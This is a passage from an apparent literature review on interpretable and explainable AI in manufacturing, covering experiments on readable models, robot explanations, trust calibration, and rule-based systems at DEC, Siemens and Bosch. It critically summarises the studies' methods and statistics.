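*The Usability of Description Logics* (Warren, Mulholland and colleagues, 2014) tested how well people understand the features that engineers use most often. Participants understood most of them without difficulty but misread others because of common misconceptions. They also took longer to confirm inferences with more steps or more complex relations. A certifier can learn the formal meaning of a statement, but a fitter who sees the same statement on a cobot's screen will probably take the words in their everyday sense.

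The layout of a model also affects how well people understand it. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked business students to answer questions about classification models in four formats: decision tables, decision trees, if-then rules, and rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. The students answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, and also voted them easiest to use.

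A decision table for the handover of a torque driver might look like this:

| Gripper holds the driver? | Path clear? | Fitter has a free hand? | What the cobot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | hands over the driver |
| yes | yes | no | waits |
| yes | no | either | waits |
| no | either | either | fetches the driver |

A plausible advantage of decision tables is that a reader can check whether every combination of answers appears in exactly one row. In a list of rules, it is not easy to see whether two rules conflict or a case is missing. But tables grow quickly. Three yes-or-no questions have 8 combinations of answers and ten have 1,024, so a table that suits a handover may not suit a whole assembly procedure.

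### Building and following behaviour trees

*User Experience of the CoSTAR System for Instruction of Collaborative Robots* (Paxton et al., 2017) reports a study in which five people built behaviour trees for a robot arm. They were students with experience in robotics, engineering or computer science, whom the researchers considered similar to technically skilled non-experts such as manufacturing engineers. After a demonstration of 10 to 15 minutes, participants had 15 minutes to program the arm to move blocks around an obstacle in three increasingly difficult tasks. Two used a basic version of the software, one had a version with motion planning, one had a version with object detection, and one had a version with both.

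Four participants completed the first two tasks, but nobody completed the third, which also required the arm to connect a part to one of the blocks. In interviews, participants described the trees as easy to understand, perhaps because the nodes changed colour as the tree ran. They had more trouble with trees that somebody else had made. The researchers gave them a finished tree at the start of each task, and several participants deleted it and began again. A maintenance technician would usually also have to read a tree that someone else wrote.

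Most of the problems arose because participants misunderstood what an operation would make the robot do. For example, some assumed that an object's number would always refer to the same object, but the software could assign it a new number each time it looked at the table. They misunderstood the number even though the tree showed it correctly. The researchers responded partly by renaming menu items, for instance from "Reference" to "in coordinate frame".

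Participants also rated the software on the System Usability Scale, which runs from 0 to 100. The one participant who completed neither of the first two tasks gave the highest score, 82.5. The participant whose version had both planning and object detection finished the second task in 3 minutes 8 seconds, by far the fastest time, but gave a score of 67.5 and was not confident in the solution. Five people are too few to compare the versions, but these cases show why researchers shouldn't use satisfaction as a measure of performance.

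A robot can also use its behavior tree to answer questions. In *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, Han, Giger and colleagues (2021) arranged trees into goals, subgoals, steps and actions. An algorithm can explain why the robot is doing something by naming the step, subgoal or goal one level above it. The team demonstrated the algorithm on a robot collecting gearbox parts and on a simulated taxi. These demonstrations show that the algorithm can generate answers, but they don't show whether people understand them.

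There is some evidence about how long a robot's explanations should be. In a survey of 366 people by Han, Phillips and Yanco, participants wanted robots to explain themselves briefly and to answer only a few follow-up questions. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi tested understanding in an online experiment. Participants watched clips of a robot moving or folding cloth, put the clips in order and answered questions about what the robot intended. Some saw short captions such as "Folding the cloth", some saw longer ones and the rest saw none.

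On a scale from 0 to 8, participants averaged 7.19 with short captions, 6.63 with no captions and 5.75 with detailed ones. Two other groups saw captions only when the robot did something unexpected. They averaged 5.95 with short captions and 6.73 with detailed ones. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers recruited 85 people but kept 58 after quality checks, and the smallest group had six people. Nair and her colleagues suggest that a short explanation is enough to improve transparency, but their data don't establish that it helps.

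### A model that people could predict but not correct

Understanding an agent is useful if it helps people decide when to follow it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether it does in four experiments with 3,800 online recruits in total. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present an accidental pattern as a prediction.

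Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. The researchers varied whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its weights. The model that used two facts added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom.

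The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments and seeing their actual prices, participants moved on to twelve new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated two measures:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of the prediction|

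deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate of the price|

A low simulation error means that the participant can predict the model, and a low deviation means that the participant follows it.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the most accurate at predicting their model's output, so in this sense the simple model was easier to understand. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other participants followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though following it more closely would have made their price estimates more accurate. Participants with a model estimated prices better than those without one, but on average less accurately than the model alone.

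The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people could correct the model. They made up the first, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms added $1.05 million to the predicted price, although few buyers would pay that much for them in a one-bedroom apartment. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who couldn't. The second was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Participants without a model estimated its price best, and those who saw the weights did worse than those who saw only the prediction.

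The second experiment, with 750 new participants, used prices typical of the United States as a whole and produced much the same results. In both experiments, participants who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output, following it, and estimating prices. This fits Lipton's objection about the size of readable models.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, asked for a price before participants saw the model and again afterwards. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

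weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and changes the estimate to $1.2 million, the weight of advice is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Participants' weight of advice was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model. This time, however, seeing the model's weights didn't make people worse at correcting the large errors.

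Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the weights could work out the model's inflated price, which may have influenced their own estimates. Participants with a hidden model often assumed it would adjust for the unusual number of bathrooms, so they guessed a lower prediction and started from that. The weights may also have distracted people from the apartment itself. Participants in the third experiment avoided both problems by making their own estimates first.

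The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the step in which participants guessed the prediction. Those who saw the weights were still worse at correcting the model, so that step can't be the whole explanation. Other participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. This supports the explanation that the weights draw attention away from unusual features of the case.

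A fitter could face the same problem. If a cobot displays five correct rules for choosing a drill bit, he may check that the choice follows from the rules but not notice that today's panel is made of a different material. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose that designers warn users about unusual cases, ask for the user's judgement before showing the model's, and hide the details until the user asks for them. They tested the warning directly, but not hiding the details. A warning also depends on software that can recognise unusual cases, whereas the researchers knew in advance which apartments in their experiment were unusual.

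The linear models were interpretable by construction whether or not participants could see the weights, so the experiments compare showing a readable model with hiding it. They don't compare a readable model with a black box that has a post-hoc explanation. The participants were members of the public working on house prices, and most had probably never seen these models before. An experienced inspector might notice an unusual blade despite the display.

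The researchers could see from the readable weights that the model added a large sum for every bathroom, and they used this to design an apartment on which it would fail. A developer or certifier could find faults in the same way. Readable knowledge may therefore make an agent safer before anyone uses it, even if showing that knowledge to workers doesn't help them.

### A robot that shows its plan

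Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared a symbolic explanation with others in *A tale of two explanations*. Their robot learned to open medicine bottles from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. The full system combined two ways of choosing the robot's next action. A symbolic planner used a grammar of action sequences, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, and a neural network called the haptic model predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper.

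The researchers showed videos of the robot to 150 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in five groups. Each student watched one successful and one failed attempt to open the same bottle. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw the symbolic plan, the forces on the gripper, or both, as the robot moved. After each video, the fifth group read a short explanation, written by the researchers, of why the robot had succeeded or failed.

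Students then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. Next, they watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted the robot's next action at each step from eight options. The table compares each group with the students who saw only the videos.

| Explanation | Rated trust | Predicting the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and forces | higher (p = 0.019) | better (p = 0.002) |
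| Plan only | higher (p = 0.027) | better (p = 0.004) |
| Forces only | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Text summary | no significant difference | better (p = 0.036) |

The symbolic plan raised trust and helped students predict the robot's behavior. The text summary also helped them predict it but didn't significantly raise trust, so the two measures don't always change together. The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on prediction. The five groups form ten pairs, and comparing more pairs makes it more likely that one will differ by chance. A strict correction would require p < 0.005 (0.05/10) for each comparison. The two strongest results on prediction would meet that threshold, but none of the results on trust would.

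Edmonds and colleagues argue that the components that best promote trust are not necessarily the ones that contribute most to performance. In the robot tests, each method made 31 attempts to open each of five bottles, for a total of 155. The combined system succeeded significantly more often than either component alone, but the planner and the haptic model didn't differ significantly from each other. The evidence for the argument therefore comes mainly from particular bottles. The haptic model did better than the planner on the bottle with the most complex lock, where feeling the forces mattered most, yet showing people those forces did not significantly raise their trust.

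If a manufacturer displayed only the plan, an operator would see the easiest part of the system to follow but could miss the part that determines whether the cap comes off. All groups watched the same videos, so any increase in trust came from the explanation, not from better robot performance. The researchers don't compare the trust ratings with the robot's success rate, so the higher ratings could have been better or worse calibrated. They treat correct predictions as a second measure of trust, but someone can correctly predict that a robot is about to fail. Students also never had to decide whether to rely on the robot.

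### Factory inspectors and plant operators

Experiments with industrial staff have mostly tested other kinds of aid. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment at a Siemens factory, in which all the available workers on one shift labelled electronic products as faultless or defective from images. Each worker had 35 minutes to assess 200 images, or about 10 seconds per image. They made 9,600 assessments, which implies 48 workers.

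Every worker saw a quality score from an AI system. One group also saw a heatmap that marked the supposed location of any defect. The scores were the same for both groups, so the researchers could attribute any difference to the heatmaps. They measured the share of defective products that workers found, and also the *balanced accuracy*:

balanced accuracy = (share of defective products found + share of faultless products passed) / 2

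Balanced accuracy is useful when defects are rare. If 10 of 200 products were defective, a worker who passed everything would be right 95% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

Workers with heatmaps performed better than those with the scores alone. This is evidence from real factory workers that an explanation can improve decisions, although the heatmaps were post-hoc pictures with no symbols or rules. The heatmaps also had a practical advantage over the weights in the apartment experiments, because they showed inspectors where on the product to look for a defect, while the weights directed attention to the model. Being able to check an explanation against the physical object probably matters more than whether the explanation is symbolic. A fitter can likewise check a cobot's message that "this bit is 8 mm wide" by measuring the bit.

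Control rooms offer a closer parallel to readable knowledge. *Ecological interface design*, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, builds a display from the functional structure of a plant. Conventional displays show pipes, pumps and sensor readings, and operators have to work out how the readings fit together. An ecological display also shows what the equipment is for and which physical laws connect the readings. For a tank, one such law is

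inflow − outflow = rate at which the contents increase

If 12 litres per second flow into a tank and 10 flow out, its contents should increase by 2 litres per second. If the level doesn't change, a display that draws this balance shows the mismatch, so an operator can suspect a leak or a faulty sensor even if no engineer planned for that fault.

Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, compared a conventional display with two ecological ones in a simulated petrochemical process run by professional operators. One of the ecological displays also included information about the operators' tasks. Operators performed better with the ecological displays, most clearly with the one that included task information.

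Burns, Skraaning and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control*, obtained more mixed results with crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. They measured *situation awareness*, or how well operators know what is happening and what is likely to follow. In scenarios without a procedure, the ecological display improved awareness compared with a traditional display and a more modern conventional one, mainly while crews were detecting the problem. It gave no consistent advantage in scenarios with a procedure, and crews did worse with it on some individual measures.

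These trials tested operators' understanding of the plant, not whether they relied correctly on an AI agent. They suggest that a control-room adviser could help most in unfamiliar situations by showing its model of the plant, for example by showing that the flows into and out of a tank don't balance. The operator could check this against the instruments before accepting a recommendation. In routine situations, a fitter or operator who already has a good procedure may gain little from a model of why it works.

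### Why rated trust and correct reliance differ

A worker can come to trust an agent more overall while catching fewer of its mistakes. Suppose an inspection assistant gives 100 verdicts, 90 right and 10 wrong, and an inspector can follow or reverse each one. The following invented numbers show what could happen when the manufacturer adds a readable explanation.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
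|---|---|---|
| Inspector follows a right verdict | 81 | 88 |
| Inspector reverses a right verdict | 9 | 2 |
| Inspector follows a wrong verdict | 4 | 7 |
| Inspector reverses a wrong verdict | 6 | 3 |
| Correct final decisions | 87 | 91 |

With the explanation, the inspector follows the assistant 95 times instead of 85 and makes more correct decisions. A questionnaire would probably also show more trust. But the inspector now accepts seven of the assistant's ten mistakes instead of four. If those mistakes are missed cracks, and overruling a correct verdict only causes a second inspection, the explanation has made the work less safe. Researchers can detect this only if they count how often the inspector follows right and wrong verdicts separately, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues analysed unusual apartments separately.

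People who can predict an agent's output may still miss its errors, because noticing errors requires different knowledge. A participant needs to know a model's weights to predict its price for a three-bathroom apartment, but recognizing that the price is wrong requires knowing what buyers want. Rudin draws this distinction between understanding a model and understanding the world. An explanation can make an error seem more natural, because the reader can see how it follows from the rules.

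Stated trust can also differ from behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported 0.25 points more confidence, on a five-point scale, in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but followed both equally closely. The second experiment didn't reproduce the difference in confidence. In Rosenthal and Carter's *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (2020), participants supervised a robot while doing a task of their own. The researchers measured trust partly by how willing participants were to concentrate on that task. Explaining the robot's behaviour had an effect at first, but it faded over repeated trials. Participants' survey answers didn't reflect the changes in their behaviour. A ten-minute study could therefore find an effect that would disappear during a worker's first shift.

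The way a robot talks can raise people's trust in it without improving their work. Heron and Lau's *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports an in-person pilot study, run in late 2025, in which participants solved puzzles with help from a small social robot and then completed a 21-item trust questionnaire. One version of the robot's software offered encouragement and extra help when it detected signs of frustration, while the other mostly answered direct questions. Participants rated the encouraging version as more trustworthy when spoken communication worked well enough, but their accuracy on the puzzles did not differ reliably between versions.

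The study compared styles of conversation, not explanations, and dropouts prevented fully random assignment. Its result still suggests that if a cobot's spoken explanation in a factory test is both friendlier and more informative than the alternative, a rise in trust might come from the friendliness.

Researchers have also begun to estimate trust from behaviour. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm help people pour chemicals, a potentially dangerous task. An algorithm varied the arm's speed, its distance from the person and the height of its movement, and after each change participants chose which of two movements they trusted more. The researchers trained models to predict these choices from measurements such as how much participants watched the gripper, how far they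 moved and how quickly they reacted. The best model predicted about 84% of the choices correctly.

This method could follow changes in trust during a shift, which a questionnaire at the end can't do. But the same behaviour can have several causes, and Campagna and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether people who distrust a robot move away or freeze. The models were also trained on the trust participants reported, so they predict stated trust and don't measure whether it was justified. The algorithm that varied the robot's movements searched for the ones people trusted most. Following Lee and See's advice to aim for appropriate trust would also require comparing people's trust in each movement with how safe it was. The study's SHAP explanations show how the models estimated trust, not why the robot moved as it did.

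A better test of calibration compares people's beliefs with what the robot can do. Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Show Me What You Can Do*, did this for an arm's reach. They express the mismatch as

mismatch = Σ |person's belief that the arm can reach point x − true value for x|

The belief ranges from 0 to 1, and the true value is 1 if the arm can reach the point and 0 if it can't. If someone is 80% sure the arm can reach a point that is too far away, that point adds 0.8 to the total.

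The software chose a few movements to reduce this mismatch, mainly ones that moved the arm through places where people were likely to underestimate its reach. Participants watched the movements, estimated where the arm could go, and then worked with it to clear a table. Watching the movements made their estimates more accurate and the joint work more efficient. Participants also rated the robot as more predictable and reliable.

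Trust and correct reliance improved together here, probably because the demonstration taught people a limit they needed to know when deciding which objects to leave for the arm and which to pick up themselves. The robot showed this limit through movement, without words or symbols. A readable statement such as "I can't reach beyond the yellow line" might work as well, but the experiment didn't test one. A statement may be the only practical option for an agent whose limits are harder to show through movement, such as one that confuses sealant cartridges.

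### People and AI working together

Scaraggi and colleagues cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a review of over 300 effect sizes from over 100 experimental studies of people working with AI. An *effect size* expresses the result of one comparison on a common scale, and a study can contribute several. Scaraggi and colleagues describe the review as covering 370 experiments, but according to *AutoAnalysis* (2026), 370 is the number of effect sizes.

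Vaccaro and her colleagues used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average of the combination − average of the better one alone) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. The average was g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. To give an invented example, if the better partner alone scored 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of −0.23 would mean that the combination scored about 77.7.

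The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, they did better with it than alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. The apartment experiments fit the second pattern, since participants would have done better on ordinary apartments by following the model. But a combination that falls short of the better partner can still do better than an unaided person, as most participants with a model did.

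*AutoAnalysis* uses AI agents to update this kind of review. The agents search for new experiments, decide which to include and extract the results, following a protocol that the researchers registered in advance. Among experiments that also measured the AI alone, people and AI together again performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Both reviews cover many tasks and kinds of AI, so neither average predicts how well a fitter would work with a cobot. But they do show that a factory can't assume it will get the best available decisions by adding a person to check an agent or an agent to advise a person.

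### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare an inherently interpretable agent with a post-hoc explained one among industrial workers. The Siemens experiment tested industrial workers, but it compared a post-hoc explanation with no explanation. The apartment experiments used an interpretable model, but they recruited participants online and included no post-hoc alternative. Demonstrations of readable robots don't make the comparison either. For instance, the study of AXON's robot narratives gave every participant a text from the same ontology. Scaraggi and colleagues also note that researchers have done little work on systems that combine neural networks and symbols for collaboration with people.

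A fair comparison would give both agents the same accuracy and, as far as possible, the same mistakes. Otherwise workers might rely more on one agent just because it was right more often. One group could see the rule or concepts the interpretable agent uses to decide, a second could see a post-hoc explanation of the other agent, and a third could see only the verdicts. Researchers would then count how often workers followed correct verdicts and reversed wrong ones under realistic time pressure. They would need more than one session to find out whether the effect lasted.

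It is difficult to test which of two explanations better helps workers catch an agent's mistakes, because a good agent makes few of them. Suppose that workers reverse 60% of wrong verdicts with one explanation and 75% with the other. Researchers would need about 150 wrong verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 0.05 significance level. If the agents were wrong once in 20 verdicts, each group would need about 3,000 verdicts, and more in practice because decisions by the same worker tend to be alike. Researchers could add mistakes to shorten the trial, but workers would then be judging a less reliable agent and might check it more carefully than they would in their normal work.

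## Observation and surveys in plants

Factories have used readable knowledge bases since about 1980. Companies usually judge them by accuracy, time and cost, which show whether a system is useful but not whether people notice its mistakes.

### XCON: thousands of readable rules

Customers of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) ordered every cable, device and piece of software for a VAX computer separately, and a typical system had about 90 components. Salespeople often lacked the technical knowledge to check an order, so hardware could arrive without the right cables. DEC tried to write a conventional program for the task and failed, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. It then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. His program, first called R1 and later XCON, produced a complete specification from a customer's requirements.

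XCON stored its knowledge as if-then rules. A simplified, invented example might be:

IF a cabinet contains a disk controller AND has no power supply AND has room for one, THEN put a power supply in the cabinet and add it to the order.

Each rule that XCON applies changes the unfinished configuration, which may make other rules applicable. The program keeps applying rules until the configuration is complete.

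By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, and it was estimated to save DEC $25 million a year. If that accuracy held for all the orders, between 1,600 and 4,000 contained a mistake. The estimated savings came from faster assembly, more satisfied customers and less need to give away parts when technicians made errors. These are benefits of correct configurations, so a black box with the same accuracy would have saved DEC about as much.

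Writing the rules down revealed that DEC's experts sometimes disagreed about the best configuration, and settling these disagreements improved the computers that DEC delivered. Engineers who train a network on past orders could easily miss such disagreements, because the network would learn some compromise between the experts' habits.

XCON continued to perform satisfactorily, but engineers found it increasingly difficult to change. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. Another account gives a total of about 2,500 rules. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback to emerge after DEC put the program into use.

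The difficulty is that rules affect one another. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that puts a new network card in the first free slot of a cabinet. The rule is correct for the card, but an older rule may put a disk controller in the same slot. XCON would then leave out the controller or add an unnecessary second cabinet. The engineer can't see this conflict by reading either rule alone. With 6,200 rules, there are about 19 million pairs. Most pairs don't interact, but the engineer has to know which ones do.

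Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, identify another cause, which is that large rule bases usually don't specify what function each rule performs. An engineer can see that a rule adds a power supply under certain conditions but may not know whether the rule exists to meet a safety limit, to work around a faulty product or to let a later rule apply. Physicians could sometimes fill a similar gap in MYCIN's rules from their own training, but a new engineer at DEC would have had to ask whoever wrote the rule.

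DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it to make maintenance easier. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version's potential while DEC was still writing it. Middlesex University describes the rewriting as expensive.

The history of XCON, which DEC depended on for years, supports Lipton's objection that a system with readable parts can still be hard to read as a whole. A neural network would not necessarily have been cheaper to maintain, because DEC changed its products constantly and engineers would have had to retrain and retest the network. With rules, they could at least change one product's entry directly, even if they couldn't be sure what else would change.

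### One turbine rule for fifty machines

Siemens had the same problem on a larger scale. By 2017 it had a library of more than 200,000 rules for diagnosing faults from sensor signals. A typical Siemens gas turbine has about 2,000 sensors, and engineers need about 300 rules to check whether a turbine has finished flushing residues out of its fuel nozzles and other parts, a process called purging. Many of these rules differ only in the sensors they name. Engineers often found it easier to write a new set of rules than to understand and adapt an old one.

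Researchers built a prototype in which a rule describes the kind of sensor it needs, and an ontology and a database supply each turbine's sensors. The table shows two purging rules, simplified and written in plain English instead of the software's notation.

| Event | Old rule, first turbine | Old rule, second turbine | New rule, any turbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purging starts | Average of speed sensors 1–3 is above 1,300 | Average of speed sensors 4–7 is above 1,000 | Average of all rotor speed sensors in the starting component is above this turbine's purging speed |
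| Purging ends | Average of speed sensors 1–3 is below 800 | Average of speed sensors 4–7 is below 700 | The same average is below this turbine's non-purging speed |

Another rule combines these events with the flame signal. If the main flame burned for at least ten seconds and went out, and purging then started and stopped at the expected times, the system reports that purging is over.

The new rule is easier to understand because it names what the engineer is interested in, but it doesn't show how many sensors it uses. The old rule for the second turbine shows that it uses four. If somebody forgets to enter the fourth sensor in the database, the new rule averages the other three and its text looks the same, so the engineer has to check the database as well as the rule. This is a grounding problem, although the fault would be in an equipment list rather than a camera.

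Software translates the rule that people read into database code, which the computer then runs. In tests, this code was between 109 and 568 lines long. The readable rule determines the code, so it is more than a description added afterwards, but whether it matches what the computer does depends on the translation being correct.

Six engineers and data scientists at Siemens tried both languages. After a short introduction, each of them wrote rules for ten diagnostic tasks, first for one turbine and then for larger numbers. All of them wrote every task correctly. The total times, averaged over the participants, were:

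| Number of turbines | Old rule language | New rule language | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 seconds | 90 seconds | 78% |
| 50 | 2,100 seconds | 240 seconds | 89% |

The percentages are calculated from the times. The researchers' conclusion mentions savings of "up to 66%", which doesn't match these totals. By either figure the saving is large, because participants using the old language had to find each sensor in the database, copy its name into a rule, and repeat this for every turbine.

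The times exclude the work of preparing the system. Domain experts from Siemens's business units and specialists from its research department wrote the ontology, and the team made 376 mappings to connect it to the data. If each mapping took half an hour (an invented figure), the mappings alone would take 188 hours. At the rate measured for 50 turbines, engineers would have to write about 3,600 diagnostic tasks to recover that time. The prototype may still save that much time sooner, because Siemens engineers spend up to 80% of their diagnostic time writing rules, and the study did not measure later changes to the rules or their reuse.

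The study was also small, and each person did the same tasks in both languages, so practice in one could have made them faster in the other. More importantly, it measured how quickly people write rules, not whether an engineer who receives the message "purging is over" can tell when it is wrong.

The prototype worked on two years of data from 50 turbines but was not part of Siemens's production processes in 2017. The researchers considered it too immature and still had to develop ways of managing the rules. *SemDia*, a demonstration of the system, includes an automatic check for redundant or inconsistent rules. This check addresses part of what made XCON hard to maintain, because a program can compare thousands of rules, more than a person could keep in mind. It would not detect a wrong purging speed if all the rules agreed on it.

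### Readable pipelines for welding at Bosch

Car makers join metal sheets by resistance spot welding, in which an electric current heats the sheets until they fuse. One bad weld can stop a whole assembly line, and manufacturers traditionally check welds by destroying finished car bodies. Bosch wants to predict weld quality from data instead. This requires welding engineers to work with machine learning specialists.

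*Executable Knowledge Graph for Transparent Machine Learning in Welding Monitoring at Bosch* (2022) proposes a knowledge graph as a common language for the two groups. The graph describes a *pipeline*, the series of steps that turns raw data into a prediction. A small, simplified graph might contain these triples:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: split the data | has next task | Step 2: train a model |
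| Step 2: train a model | has input | welding current, spot diameter |
| Step 2: train a model | has method | linear regression |
| Step 2: train a model | has next task | Step 3: test the model |

The graph is *executable*, meaning software reads it from start to finish and runs the matching code for each step. If an engineer changes the method in the graph, the computer runs the changed method. The graph therefore matches the pipeline, unlike a diagram in a manual, which can become outdated.

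The graph doesn't explain the model's predictions. If an engineer replaces "linear regression" with "LSTM", a type of neural network for sequences, the graph stays just as readable, but the engineer can no longer see how the model weighs its inputs. Bosch has used both methods. In a test with 14 experts, the best pipeline for one welding machine used linear regression and had an average error of 1.61%, while the best for another used an LSTM and had an average error of 1.94%. Even the linear model may be hard to follow, because the data include 188 single measurements and settings for each weld, plus four curves recorded every millisecond.

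*ExeKGLib* (Klironomos, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's software, which is now an open-source library. Bosch staff build pipelines in an internal graphical interface by dragging steps onto a canvas and connecting them, and the team planned to publish a similar interface at the end of 2025. A language-model assistant can suggest steps and methods. The library generates part of its vocabulary from the documentation of existing Python software. Engineers can regenerate that part when the software changes, which reduces the maintenance that was a problem at DEC.

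Before a pipeline runs, the library checks it against formal constraints. For example, every step must have exactly one compatible method, and a training step needs at least two inputs, one for the data and one for the correct answers. These checks prevent many errors that would stop the program, but they don't show whether the pipeline makes sense. A pipeline that predicts spot diameter from a column that already contains the diameter would pass, and its excellent results would be worthless.

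Klironomos and colleagues also summarise two earlier user studies. In one, 28 experts in fields such as machine learning, welding and sensor engineering worked on data analysis tasks with and without the system. Machine learning experts explained each task, and the others then carried it out. With the system, participants completed more tasks in less time, and those without a machine learning background completed some tasks they couldn't do before. The summary doesn't include times or completion rates, so readers can't judge the size of the improvement.

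On a scale from 1 to 5, the system scored 4.28 for "transparency" and 4.87 for reusability. The transparency questions were about whether the system made basic concepts easy to grasp, whether experts could confidently help others with it, and whether it hindered communication. A high score means that participants found it easier to talk about machine learning, not that they understood why a model had rejected a particular weld.

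In the study with 14 experts, ease of communication scored 4.70. Data scientists and domain experts each rated whether the *other* group would find the ontology easy to understand and whether it offered common ground for discussion. People sometimes misjudge what their colleagues understand. A simple test would have been to give each group a description written by the other and ask questions about its content.

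Klironomos and colleagues also make the wider claims that the software has improved communication between experts at Bosch and could increase society's trust in AI. The ratings give some support to the claim about communication, but neither study measured society's trust. Bosch hopes to destroy fewer car bodies for testing, but the paper reports no such reduction. Achieving it depends on accurate predictions at least as much as on readable pipelines.

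### Teaming.AI: a shared model of people and process

The graphs at Siemens and Bosch describe machines and data. The European research project Teaming.AI set out to include people as well. *Towards a Reference Software Architecture for Human-AI Teaming in Smart Manufacturing* (Haindl and Khan, 2022) describes a design in which a knowledge graph holds a shared model of the manufacturing process and of the factors that affect trust between operators and AI.

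One of the project's industrial partners machines large, heavy metal parts. Operators have to clamp them into the machine by hand, which takes up much of the production time and risks injury. The parts vary too much for a robot to do the job reliably. In the planned system, cameras follow the operator and the part, while the graph stores the part's shape, the usual order of the steps and the safety guidelines. The software compares the camera images with the graph and warns the operator about hazards or recommends a better way to handle the part. Since something may block the cameras' view, the system also shows how confident it is and asks the operator when the situation is ambiguous.

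The graph's *static* part covers the product and the process and rarely changes. Its *dynamic* part covers what is happening on the shop floor, and a machine learning component adds facts to it. A certifier could read both parts, but would need to know which facts people entered, which came from sensors and which the software predicted. For example, an engineer may have written the triple (operator, is at risk from, part 12) after an accident, or an algorithm may have predicted it.

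The learning component first converts the graph's triples into an embedding, whose numbers are generally as hard for people to interpret as those of a word embedding. An operator who looked up the relevant triples might therefore see the information the software had stored but not how it used that information to produce a recommendation.

Haindl and Khan report no results from factories. They planned to apply the design at three companies, in car manufacturing, energy systems and precision machining, and to interview software architects and operators afterwards. The project identified its main challenges in workshops over six months, with 15 researchers and with experts from the companies, such as production and quality managers. One of the researchers specialised in human factors, but the paper lists no machine operators among the participants. The model's trust factors therefore began as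 the views of researchers and managers about what operators need.

### What workers want to know

Engineers, data scientists and other specialists tested the systems at Siemens and Bosch. They could study a rule or a graph for several minutes, and understanding it was part of their job. A fitter working beside a cobot doesn't have that time, and interpreting rules or graphs isn't part of the job. Both companies also tested technology that they were helping to develop, on their own data and with their own staff, so other factories might find the technology less useful.

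Researchers have few ordinary workplaces where they can observe cobots. Leesakul, Clos and Hyde (2024), in *Not the Law's First Rodeo*, note that industry has yet to adopt cobots widely and that most still stand in cages, at least in the United Kingdom. Workers who share space with a cobot are likely to be in companies that are unusually enthusiastic about the technology, and colleagues who disliked the robot may have moved to other jobs. A survey in such a plant could easily overestimate how much workers in general would trust a cobot.

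Some research on trust uses substitutes for workers. *Designing Trust in Human-Cobot Interactions* (2024) describes a workshop in which engineering and product design students took part in storytelling and role-play. The researchers used the workshop to map people's thoughts and feelings while working with a cobot. The map can help researchers decide what to ask in a factory, but it can't replace answers from people who have worked beside a robot there.

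In *Towards a cognitive assistant supporting human operators*, Angulo, Chacón and Ponsa (2023) draw on earlier research to list what an assistant should do for its human colleagues. It should track what each team member is doing, report important changes, follow the progress of the task, and help correct errors in good time, without distracting people from their main work. They also want the system to be predictable, so that it causes fewer "automation surprises", in which a machine does something its operator did not expect.

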